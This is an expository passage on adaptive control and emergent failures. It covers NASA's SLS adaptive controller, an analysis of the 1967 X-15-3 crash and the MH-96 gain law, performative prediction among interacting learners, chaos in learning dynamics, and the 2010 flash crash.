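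### Adding learned models

The scalar law extends to plants with complicated unknown behaviour. The designer writes the unknown part as *θ*·*φ*(*x*), where *φ* is a list of known functions and *θ* a list of weights, and the controller adjusts each weight in proportion to the error times its function. The functions can come from a neural network trained beforehand, so only the final weights adapt during operation. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, research on controlling non-linear systems with neural networks grew rapidly in the 1990s, as did recognition of the close ties between adaptive control and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score of its performance.

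A learned model reduces the structural error but rarely removes it. Any part of the plant that the network fails to represent acts as a disturbance on the adaptive law and can make the weights drift. Enough excitation is also harder to provide. In a linear loop, each sinusoid can determine two parameters, so 1,000 adaptive weights would need about 500 different frequencies, which ordinary operation seldom supplies. Modified adaptive laws remain useful with learned models. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare them to regularisation in machine learning, which discourages large weights.

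### One adjustable number in a rocket

NASA took a more cautious route with the Space Launch System, the rocket it built to send crews toward the Moon. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* (VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues) describes an adaptive part that adjusts an otherwise well-tuned classical controller when the rocket or its surroundings behave unexpectedly. The adaptive part multiplies the controller's output by a single gain that it varies during flight. When the gain is 1, the rocket flies as if the adaptive part were absent.

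The block diagram in NASA's *Testing the SLS Adaptive Augmenting Control* (2015) includes a reference model, an adaptive law, and a pair of filters that pick out fast oscillations. In simplified form, a large error relative to the model raises the gain, fast oscillation in the control signal lowers it, and leakage returns it toward 1, all within fixed limits. The response to oscillation addresses the weakness that Rohrs and colleagues exposed, because the gain falls when the loop begins to excite vibrations that the model leaves out.

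Because only one number changes, engineers can calculate ordinary stability margins at every value in its range. These margins are good evidence of stability but not a complete proof, because moving between settings that are each stable can still destabilise a system, as the aircraft with two modes showed.

In 2013 NASA tested prototype software on an F/A-18 jet that repeatedly flew trajectories resembling a rocket's ascent, over five flights according to Avgeekery's *F-18s help develop flight control system for new deep space rocket*. *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, reports a test in which the software had to suppress a structural vibration that engineers had deliberately made unstable. Using an aircraft let the engineers create such faults and recover from them, which nobody would attempt on a rocket launch.

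The controller first flew to space on Artemis I, an uncrewed mission, in November 2022. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes the preparations. The successful launch shows that the adaptive part did not disrupt a rocket that was flying as expected. It is weaker evidence that the controller would save a rocket that was flying badly, which is the case NASA designed it for. The F/A-18 tests remain the more direct evidence on that point.

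## The X-15 accident of 1967

Long before it built the Space Launch System, NASA flew a controller that lowered its gain when it detected oscillation. According to NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, the adaptive part of the rocket's controller borrows concepts from the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Only the third of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 entered a spin soon after the top of its climb, came out of it, and then broke up. Its pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force, died.

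*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) notes that no other flight accident had killed the crew of an aircraft or spacecraft with adaptive control. The loss of the X-15-3 is a good test of the claim that uncertainties combine to produce new failures, because several faults occurred on one flight and engineers had already seen most of them occur without lasting harm.

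### How the MH-96 set its gain

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb to 354,200 feet (108 km). The force on its control surfaces depended on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, which ranged from 1,889 pounds per square foot to almost nothing. The equivalent of *b* in the thermostat example therefore changed enormously within minutes, and a gain that worked in thin air was far too high in dense air.

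The MH-96 adjusted its gain without measuring the air at all. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it controlled pitch (nose up or down) and roll (rotation about the aircraft's length):

1. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A simple model, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll, turned the command into the rate the aircraft should have.
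2. The controller compared this with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by its gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly.
3. A filter picked out oscillation at the frequency at which this loop would start to become unstable.
4. If the oscillation was larger than a preset amplitude, the controller lowered the gain. If it was smaller, the controller raised the gain.

In simplified form, the gain *K* followed the law *K*′ = *c*(*A*₀ − *A*), where *A* is the measured amplitude of the oscillation, *A*₀ is the preset amplitude and *c* is a positive constant. The gain at which the loop begins to oscillate is the *critical* gain. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970) that the designers wanted the highest possible gain at all times, so they let the loop run with almost no gain margin, far below the usual requirement.

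This had advantages. Designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and pilots preferred the X-15-3 to the two fixed-gain aircraft for flights above the atmosphere. During re-entry, its higher gain damped out most of the oscillations before the air became dense. In 65 flights, only two persistent failures affected its performance.

This method was weak because *A* is only indirect evidence about the gain. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and sharp stick movements could all contain the frequency that the filter picked out, causing the MH-96 to lower the gain even when it was not too high. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain could rise past its critical value.

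### The flight

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the following sequence of events. Yaw is movement of the aircraft's nose to the left or right.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 leaves the B-52, and Adams ignites its rocket |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wing-tip experiment begins to arc (spark), which disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
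| 10:31:28 | Adams reports malfunction lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments |
| 10:31:34 | He switches his attitude display to a special precision mode |
| 10:31:40–10:32:00 | He rocks the wings as planned but beyond the specified angles, and a slow yaw drift to the right begins |
| 10:32:28 | He reports the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, which automatically resist rotation |
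| 10:33:05 | Just past the top of the climb, he changes to a left-hand stick that controls small rockets directly |
| 10:33:39 | He says that the controls seem "squirrelly" |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns, the aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted 45° dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 goes into a limit cycle, an oscillation that the loop sustains by itself |
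| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical noise stopped 44 seconds before the limit cycle began, so it cannot have driven that oscillation directly. The MH-96 went wrong twice, first with its gains too low and later with them too high.

### Gains too low at the top of the climb

In very thin air, the X-15's tail surfaces had almost no effect, so it relied on small rockets called reaction controls. The MH-96 switched them on when its average gain reached the 90% level and off when the gain fell to the 60% level. This saved fuel and normally worked, because a high gain meant thin air.

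The noise from the experiment contained the frequency that the filter picked out, so it repeatedly drove the gains down. Thompson and Welsh note that this would have mattered little in the atmosphere, where even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling. At high altitude, however, the lower gains switched off the rockets.

| | No electrical noise | Electrical noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense air** | Gain suits the air | Gain too low, but handling still acceptable |
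| **Thin air** | Gain near its maximum, rockets on | Gain too low, rockets off, surfaces almost useless |

This is a new failure mode in the sense defined earlier, because neither thin air nor noise alone would have caused the loss of automatic control. Both conditions also came from high altitude. A high-voltage part in the experiment's motor arced only at higher altitudes, so the noise appeared on the kind of flight that needed the rockets.

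The fault was also hard for Adams to notice. No light indicated that the rockets were off. Thompson and Welsh found that each time he was due to perform a particular manoeuvre, the rockets had just come back on, so the aircraft responded.

When he did change to the left-hand stick, he seems to have misread the attitude display. It was still in its precision mode, but according to Barshi and colleagues his inputs would have suited the normal mode. He turned the nose further and further from the direction of flight, and the automatic rockets, which would have resisted the turn, were off. The aircraft was at right angles to its path when it began to spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

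### Gains too high in the dive

During the spin, Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation hid the oscillation that would normally have lowered the gains, so all the gains reached their maximum. A protective circuit meant to detect a failed yaw gyroscope made matters worse. It treated any yaw rate above 20° per second as a failure, so about ten seconds into the spin it disconnected a working yaw gyroscope from the damper, with no indication to the pilot.

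The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into denser air, where the pitch gain should have dropped but did not. The tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20° at 26° per second, their maximum rate. Because these surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams had no effective control of either while they swung. The resulting motions overloaded the structure at about 60,000 feet.

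### What engineers and pilots had tolerated before

Most of the faults had a history:

| Fault | Earlier experience | Effect on this flight |
|---|---|---|
| Arcing motor | The experiment had flown lower without incident, and management had not required environmental tests of equipment that was not "flight critical" | Electrical noise for nearly three minutes |
| Gain below its critical value | Occurred on every flight, usually without consequence | Rockets off in thin air |
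| Rockets switching off because of a low gain | Sharp stick inputs had caused it in development, and engineers had filtered them and changed the switching logic | Noise caused it again |
| Attitude display with two modes and no indication of which was active | Pilots used the precision mode only occasionally | Adams turned the aircraft the wrong way |
| Limit cycles near maximum gain | Known in development, where engineers accepted a compromise | No recovery from the dive |

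The engineers who repaired the rocket switching had found the right weakness, but they fixed it only for stick inputs, the trigger they had seen. The mechanism in the last row had also appeared in flight before, and the aircraft and pilot had survived. On two earlier flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using all the available movement of the shared surfaces. In the case NASA describes in detail, a modest pitch command and some roll were enough to cause this, with the pitch gain far above its critical value.

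The malfunction lights, by contrast, were apparent during the flight. Telemetry (the data radioed to the ground) became erratic at 10:31:07, the flight controller acknowledged the malfunction report, and a colleague told him during the wing-rocking that Adams was having a control problem. At 10:33:25, the controller still told Adams that he was in "real good shape". He may not have known where the nose was pointing. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board later recommended a heading indicator for the control room.

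The board also speculated that disorientation had contributed to the accident, and wanted future X-15 pilots screened for sensitivity to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres. They instead stress his very heavy workload and the unreliable control.

### Describing functions and the final oscillation

Ordinary stability margins describe a linear loop, in which doubling a command doubles the response. An actuator at its maximum speed does not respond this way. A *describing function* extends the linear method by treating the non-linear part as a gain and a phase lag that depend on the size of the signal. The engineer finds both by calculating the part's output for a sine-wave input and keeping only the component at the input frequency.

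Suppose the command has amplitude *A* and frequency *ω*, and the actuator can move no faster than *R*. A small command passes unchanged. Once the command is large enough to keep the actuator at full speed all the time, the output is a triangular wave, with

gain = 4*R* ÷ (π*ωA*) and lag = arccos(π*R* ÷ 2*ωA*).

For the X-15's limit of 26° per second and one cycle per second, this gives:

| Commanded swing | Gain of the actuator | Extra lag |
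|---|---|---|
| ±4° | 1 | 0° |
| ±8° | 0.66 | 36° |
| ±16° | 0.33 | 66° |

Increasing the amplitude from ±8° to ±16° delays the movement without making it larger. That delay could eliminate a loop's entire 45° phase margin, though the lower gain also changes the frequency at which the loop would oscillate.

To find a limit cycle, an engineer looks for an amplitude and a frequency at which *LN* = −1, where *N* is the describing function and *L* is the response of the rest of the loop. An oscillation with that amplitude and frequency goes once round the loop and comes back with the same size and timing. In some loops, oscillations below that amplitude die out and those above it grow, so the loop can pass every test with small inputs.

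Jeb Orr, the technical lead of NASA's 2014 review, used this method to study the oscillation that prevented recovery. He told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation "may not have found this case". One simulation follows one set of starting conditions and commands, so it may never reach the threshold, whereas the equation covers every amplitude. But a describing function ignores the other frequencies in the output, so its answer is approximate, and Orr recommends using it together with simulation.

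The method is still in use. *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* (Marino and Sodja, 2026) applies it to actuators with limits on both speed and acceleration, and describes the combined effect of the two limits as largely unexplored.

### Did the adaptation cause the loss?

Thompson and Welsh thought the adaptive concept was partly to blame. The controller had worked as designed, but its designers had not considered this combination of conditions and pilot response.

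In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller. They represented the electrical disturbance by having the right-hand tail surface suddenly lose 80% of its effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and went into a spin, and the controller's gains went into a limit cycle. With a modern adaptive controller, the same damaged aircraft completed the flight. They attribute the difference partly to a proof of stability, which the MH-96 lacked, and claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

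The simulation shows that one set of conditions can produce a similar loss, but there is little reason to think those conditions occurred. Thompson and Welsh, who had data from the flight, describe noise that lowered the gains and disabled the rockets, not a tail surface that lost most of its effect. The simulation's controls include the engine and the aerodynamic surfaces but no reaction controls. An automatic controller replaces the pilot, so the simulation cannot reproduce a pilot misreading a display. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, but the real limit cycle began seven seconds after the spin ended.

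Their actuator model has position limits but no stated speed limit, although the real control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed in the final oscillation. The modern controller also relies on the angle of attack and the sideslip angle (the angles at which the air meets the aircraft), and NASA called the indications of both unreliable at high altitude. The claim that every flight would have been safe therefore goes well beyond the evidence. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) is more careful, and examines how the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

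In the *Journal of Aircraft* (2017), Orr and Dennehy reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that the adaptation dynamics were not a causal factor, and blame structural filters designed without accounting for rate saturation, which occurs when an actuator is already moving as fast as it can. NASA's 1971 account makes this plausible. The high gains could make the tail surfaces resonate, so engineers added a deep filter to remove the resonant frequency. The filter delayed the signal, which produced limit cycles, and the engineers settled on a compromise only after lowering the range of permitted gains. Rate saturation adds a further delay, but only during large movements.

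These two accounts conflict about the mechanism. If Orr and Dennehy are right, a fixed-gain controller with the same high gain, filters and actuators would also have oscillated. A better adaptive law would then help only if it kept the gain down or allowed for the actuators' speed limit.

The slides by Barshi and colleagues list the design of the adaptive gain control as a contributing factor, but this doesn't contradict Orr and Dennehy because the slides cover a broader question. Their criticism is that the design let a failure in the controller interfere with the pilot's control of the aircraft. That would include the rockets that went off before the spin, which have nothing to do with how the final oscillation sustained itself. Orr's name is on the slides too, so he presumably saw no contradiction.

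A narrower disagreement remains between Orr and Dennehy on one side and Thompson and Welsh on the other. Even if a fixed high gain would have caused the same oscillation, the gain was high because the adaptive law had raised it during the spin and then failed to lower it. Two simulations of the dive could separate these points, one with the gain held at its maximum and the other with it held at the value appropriate to the air. If only the first oscillated, the limit cycle would not require the gain to change during the dive, but the value left behind by adaptation would still be one of its causes, as with the thermostat's old gain. The disagreement over whether adaptation or the filters failed would then be mostly about wording.

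Both groups of investigators have an interest in showing that the accident does not discredit adaptive control in general, though this is no reason to dismiss either analysis. Dydek and colleagues design adaptive controllers, and Boeing supported their work. According to a lecture notice from ACGSC, a committee of aerospace control specialists, Orr is also the flight control specialist for the Space Launch System, whose adaptive component descends from the X-15's.

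### What one accident can show

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction. The aircraft was already climbing fast and would still have coasted over the peak, but an abort would have cancelled the wing-rocking and the precision tracking task, leaving Adams free to watch his attitude. The chance of recovery would have depended on how early the order came. At 10:31:28 nearly a minute and a half remained before the peak, and by the time the dampers dropped out only about 25 seconds remained.

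Thompson and Welsh also conclude that the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed to the left-hand stick, as the procedure required. This conclusion covers only the limit cycle, not the spin that came before it. Disengaging the controller could also have exposed Adams to another danger, because it would have removed the damping. NASA had demanded very high reliability from the MH-96 because a successful re-entry without such help was unlikely. Thompson and Welsh instead propose hardware changes, such as faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, which would have avoided the limit cycle while keeping the damping.

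If removing any one of several faults would have saved the aircraft, the loss required a combination of faults, as the claim about uncertainties predicts. But a test of the motor at low air pressure would probably have revealed the first fault, the arcing, on its own, just as a test at full power would reveal a blown fuse in the thermostat. Nobody can calculate the interaction *I* from this flight, because that would require comparable flights with each fault alone.

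The accident is also weak evidence of how dangerous adaptive control is compared with fixed gains. If the controller had made no difference and every flight had been equally risky, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that the programme's only fatal accident happened on one of the X-15-3's 65 flights. The flights were also not equally risky. NASA considered the X-15-3 the better aircraft for leaving the atmosphere, where a loss of control is hardest to correct.

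Investigators look for everything that went wrong in a crash, but uneventful flights rarely get such close study. The X-15-3's gain was away from the critical value on every flight and supercritical more than once, so some of its safe flights may have combined several of the same faults as the 1967 accident. Without a count of those flights, nobody can say how often such a combination ends in a crash.

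## Emergent behaviour when several adaptive systems interact

The X-15's controller adapted to air that did not adapt in return. Programs that forecast traffic, price loans or trade shares often work among other programs that also adjust themselves. Each program is then part of the others' environment, and the group can fail even when every member passes its own tests.

### Weak and strong emergence

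Emergent behaviour is behaviour that a whole system shows but none of its parts shows alone. For example, a traffic jam can travel backwards while every car in it drives forwards, and nobody would discover this by studying one car on an empty road.

Philosophers use "emergent" in two senses. Behaviour is *weakly* emergent if it follows from the system's parts and the rules for how they interact, but in practice one can find it only by simulating the system step by step. It is *strongly* emergent if it does not follow from those parts and rules, so one could not derive it even with unlimited computing power.

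Engineers need only the weak sense of emergence. The behaviour of a group of programs follows from their code, their inputs and the timing of their messages, and someone with a complete record of all three could replay it. Claiming strong emergence also would not help a tester, because no simulation could reveal strongly emergent behaviour in advance.

Behaviour is emergent if it appears when all the parts run together but not when a tester runs each part with the others replaced by something fixed. This is the earlier test for a new failure mode, with "the other system is adapting too" as one of the uncertainties. Behaviour that passes the test is emergent even if someone expected it. A common objection is that "emergent" only means "not foreseen", but then behaviour would stop being emergent once somebody had written it down, and the word would describe the engineers instead of the system.

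The objection is still partly right. The result of the comparison depends on what the tester puts in place of the other parts, and calling a failure emergent doesn't explain it. An explanation has to show how the parts affect one another.

### Predictions that change their own data

Even a single learner can alter the data it learns from. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on recent loans, the data reflect its earlier predictions.

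Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Retraining picks the model with the smallest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, the smoothness *β* limits how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and the convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, this factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

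They also show that retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then switches the forecast between 1 and 0 forever, and it is wrong every time. No stable forecast exists, because the outcome jumps at ½ instead of changing gradually.

The simplest case in which *ε* matters comes from their example of a biased coin. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the coin lands heads with probability ½ + *θX*. The true probability is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*, so the prediction itself shifts the coin. The best new model for the resulting data is

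*θ*′ = *μ* + *εθ*.

This has the same form as the thermostat's rule, with *ε* in place of 1 − *bK*. In the coin example *ε* must stay small, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the same equation describes any forecast of a number that the forecast pushes up or down in proportion. With squared loss, *β* and *γ* are equal, and the general condition becomes *ε* < 1 for a sensitivity that ignores sign. Starting from 0 with *μ* = 1, retraining gives:

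| *ε* | Successive models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Settles at about 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 | Grows without limit |
| −1.2 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | Swings grow without limit |

A prediction is self-fulfilling when *ε* is positive, as in the bank's case, and self-defeating when *ε* is negative, as when drivers avoid a road because it is forecast to be busy.

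A stable model is not always the best one. For the coin with *μ* = 0.2 and *ε* = 0.25, retraining settles at *θ* = 0.267. When *X* is +1, this model predicts heads with probability 0.77, which is the true probability. A model with *θ* = 0.4 predicts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, yet its average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close when the sensitivity is small and the loss is sufficiently well behaved.

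### Two learners that settle only when alone

Now suppose that two banks lend to the same people. A high rate at one bank makes a borrower more likely to default there, and also leaves less money to repay the other bank. Let *p* and *q* be the amounts by which the two banks' predicted default rates differ from the values at which both would stay put. In this invented example, each bank's own prediction has an effect of 0.6 on its next model, and the other bank's has an effect of 0.5:

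*p*′ = 0.6*p* + 0.5*q*

*q*′ = 0.5*p* + 0.6*q*.

If the second bank keeps its model fixed at *q* = 0, any error in the first shrinks by 40% per round, and the same is true with the banks swapped. If both retrain, adding the equations shows that *p* + *q* grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, and subtracting them shows that *p* − *q* shrinks to a tenth of its size. These two factors are the eigenvalues of the pair of equations. Because one of them exceeds 1, the two models drift away from zero error together.

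The table shows what happens when the first bank starts one percentage point too high:

| Round | First bank, if only it retrains | First bank, if both retrain | Second bank, if both retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A tester who looked only at the first round would see the same improvement in both cases. The error doesn't exceed its starting size until the eighth round, and by then the banks agree almost perfectly with each other, which may look reassuring.

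The growth factor is the sum of the two effects, 0.6 + 0.5, so the interaction *I* in that factor is zero. The failure is still new, as it was with the two faults that each slowed a website by 100 milliseconds. In reality, the growth would stop when the default rate reached some ceiling or a bank stopped lending.

Retraining less often doesn't help here. If each bank waits while the other retrains until it settles, the first bank settles at 1.25 times the second's error, the second then settles at 1.25 times that, and the error grows by 56% after both have had a turn. The signs of the banks' effects on each other matter more than the timing. If the first bank's predictions lowered the second's defaults by the same amount, with everything else unchanged, the errors would spiral inward, shrinking by about 22% per round.

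Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, give a general condition for several learners. Their examples include map services whose forecasts jointly determine travel times, universities whose applicants tailor their applications to several admission rules, and ride-hailing companies that compete for the same passengers. For each learner *i*, the data shift by at most *γᵢ* when the joint list of models changes by one unit, *βᵢ* is the smoothness, and *α* measures convexity. (Here *γ* has a different meaning from the one in the single-learner condition.) Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable set of models if

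*ρ* = √(Σ(*βᵢγᵢ*/*α*)²) < 1.

For the two banks, *ρ* is √(2 × (0.6² + 0.5²)) ≈ 1.10, so the condition correctly gives no guarantee. It also gives none for the version that spirals inward, which has the same *ρ*. A value above 1 is therefore a reason to study the joint system but doesn't prove that it fails. Calculating *ρ* also requires knowing how each learner's data respond to all the other learners, which a company that has tested only its own model doesn't know.

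### Cautious learners and chaos

Making each learner take smaller steps corrects overshooting, but only slows the growth of errors that reinforce themselves. Suppose a learner moves only halfway to its new model each round. For the self-defeating prediction with *ε* = −1.2, this changes the multiplier from −1.2 to −0.1, and the growing swings vanish. For the two banks, it only lowers the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.05, so errors still grow.

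*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies a case of overshooting, motivated by hedge funds. Several funds predict a price and trade on their predictions, so each fund moves the price in proportion to its capital. In the paper's mathematical model, the learners' predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction. If the learning rates are small enough for a given total influence of the learners on the outcome, the learners converge, under some technical conditions, to a joint predictive model that is both stable and optimal. But the paper also proves that, for any fixed learning rate, a large enough total influence produces chaos in the version with two features.

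Their simulation shows where the threshold lies. Each learner divides a total weight of 1 between two features and gives the first a weight *x*. With a learning rate *η*, identical learners follow the rule

*x*′ = *x* ÷ (*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*u*(*x* − 0.7))), where *u* = 20*η*(1 + *L*).

The stable weight is 0.7. Near it, each round multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.21*u*, so the learners can settle only while *u* is below about 9.5. Suppose that *η* is 0.05 and each learner has an influence of 1:

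| Identical learners | *u* | Multiplier near 0.7 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | Settles |
| 8 | 9 | −0.89 | Settles, with shrinking swings |
| 9 | 10 | −1.10 | Moves away from 0.7 |
| 14 | 15 | −2.15 | Chaotic in the simulation |

With 14 learners and a starting weight of 0.2, the next five weights are about 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. Halving the learning rate would raise the limit from 8 learners to 18, but adding a nineteenth would exceed the new limit.

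The example shows two effects that people call emergent, and neither occurs when one such learner runs alone. The first is the failure of the balance, and a short formula gives the number of learners at which it happens, without a simulation. The second is the path the weight follows after chaos sets in. Only this path is weakly emergent in the strict sense, because predicting it many rounds ahead requires computing each round.

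The theorem has limits that matter in practice. The proof assumes that all the learners start from the same model and use the same learning rate, so they behave like one large learner. Piliouras and Yu point out that a single learner with enough influence can also be chaotic. Adding learners matters only if it raises the total influence. A new fund that brings fresh capital raises *L*, but one that takes customers from existing funds may not change it.

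"Chaos" here has Li and Yorke's technical meaning, which requires an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay together. That set can still be a negligible share of all starting points, and most paths may end in a regular cycle. The proof therefore does not establish irregular behaviour from an ordinary starting point, but the simulation shows it, including in runs with noisy gradient estimates.

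### Learning in games

Game theorists found chaos among learners long before anyone wrote about performative prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time, so that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) discusses a 2002 paper by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer on players who learn this game from experience. Such players may not reach the equilibrium, and their strategies can instead change chaotically. The rules are fixed and each player has only three moves, so the complexity comes from each player adapting to an opponent who is also adapting.

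Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case, so Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random. Under some conditions the players' strategies converged to fixed points, and under others they followed limit cycles or chaotic paths. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to games with more players, each with many possible actions. They found that the range of learning parameters for which play settles shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity, and suggest that failure to settle may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

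That conclusion depends on how well random games represent real ones. The payoffs for drivers, traders and airlines are not random, and people often design rules, such as turning right to avoid a collision, to make behaviour settle. The conclusion also depends on the learning rule. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even with two players and two moves each, but raises the question of whether its algorithm represents how people learn. Players who noticed that they were repeating the same cycle of moves would probably change how they learn.

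Some recent work studies guarantees weaker than convergence. A learner has *no regret* if its average loss over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo proved that picking at random from all the models such a learner has used gives an approximately stable mixture, no matter how strongly the predictions affect the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of result to several learners.

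For the forecast that alternated between 0 and 1, a no-regret learner that takes smaller and smaller steps would hover around ½, with a squared error of about ¼, whereas full retraining has an error of 1 every time. However, the learner may have to put a great many models into use before the mixture is nearly stable, which takes time and exposes people to those models.

An outcome can also be stable in this sense but unacceptable. Suppose each bank caps its predicted default rate at ten points above the balanced value. Once both reach the cap, the prediction that best fits the data is eleven points above balance, so ten is the best permitted prediction and retraining changes nothing. The banks have stopped at the worst point in their range, much as the unstable thermostat stopped at full power.

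### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of automated systems failing together is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which lasted only minutes. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010) is the official account by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It describes how share indices already down more than 4% on the day suddenly fell another 5 to 6%, then recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

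The official account centres on a sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) names the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed and quotes the account's description of the program used, which was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". Prices were already volatile, and buyers were becoming scarce.

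| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | Selling by the program, fast automated firms and others pushes the futures down about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The fast firms trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's own software pauses trading for five seconds |

According to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, about 135 contracts changed hands for every one the fast firms kept. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect, because the firms kept passing the same positions to one another. Just before the pause, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony for the exchange operator CME.

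The selling rule treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That is reasonable when volume comes from people who want to hold the contracts, but it fails when traders pass the same contracts around. An invented calculation shows how the two automated activities could reinforce each other. Let other traders exchange *V* contracts a minute, and let each contract that the program sells set off *h* further trades among fast firms. The program's sales *s* then follow

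*s*′ = 0.09 × (*V* + (1 + *h*)*s*).

This is again *θ*′ = *μ* + *εθ*, with *ε* = 0.09(1 + *h*). If *h* is 0, sales settle at about 10% of *V*. If *h* is 5, they settle at about 20%, so the hot-potato trades double the pace of selling. If *h* is above about 10, sales would grow until the program ran out of contracts. The ratio of 135 is not an estimate of *h*, because many of those trades may have had nothing to do with the program's sales.

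MarketWatch reports that the program sold its 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale took more than five hours to sell as many. The two days differed in more than the selling rule, so the comparison can't isolate the rule's effect.

Economists and regulators have disagreed about the role of high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash*, an academic study of trade-by-trade records, concludes that they "did not cause the Flash Crash". They traded on 6 May as they had on the three days before, with small holdings and large volumes. The study cites a survey in which over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributor to that day's volatility. By contrast, the CFTC and SEC staffs stressed that automated selling and other algorithms can interact to drain a market of buyers. In the statement *Crash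 Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit".

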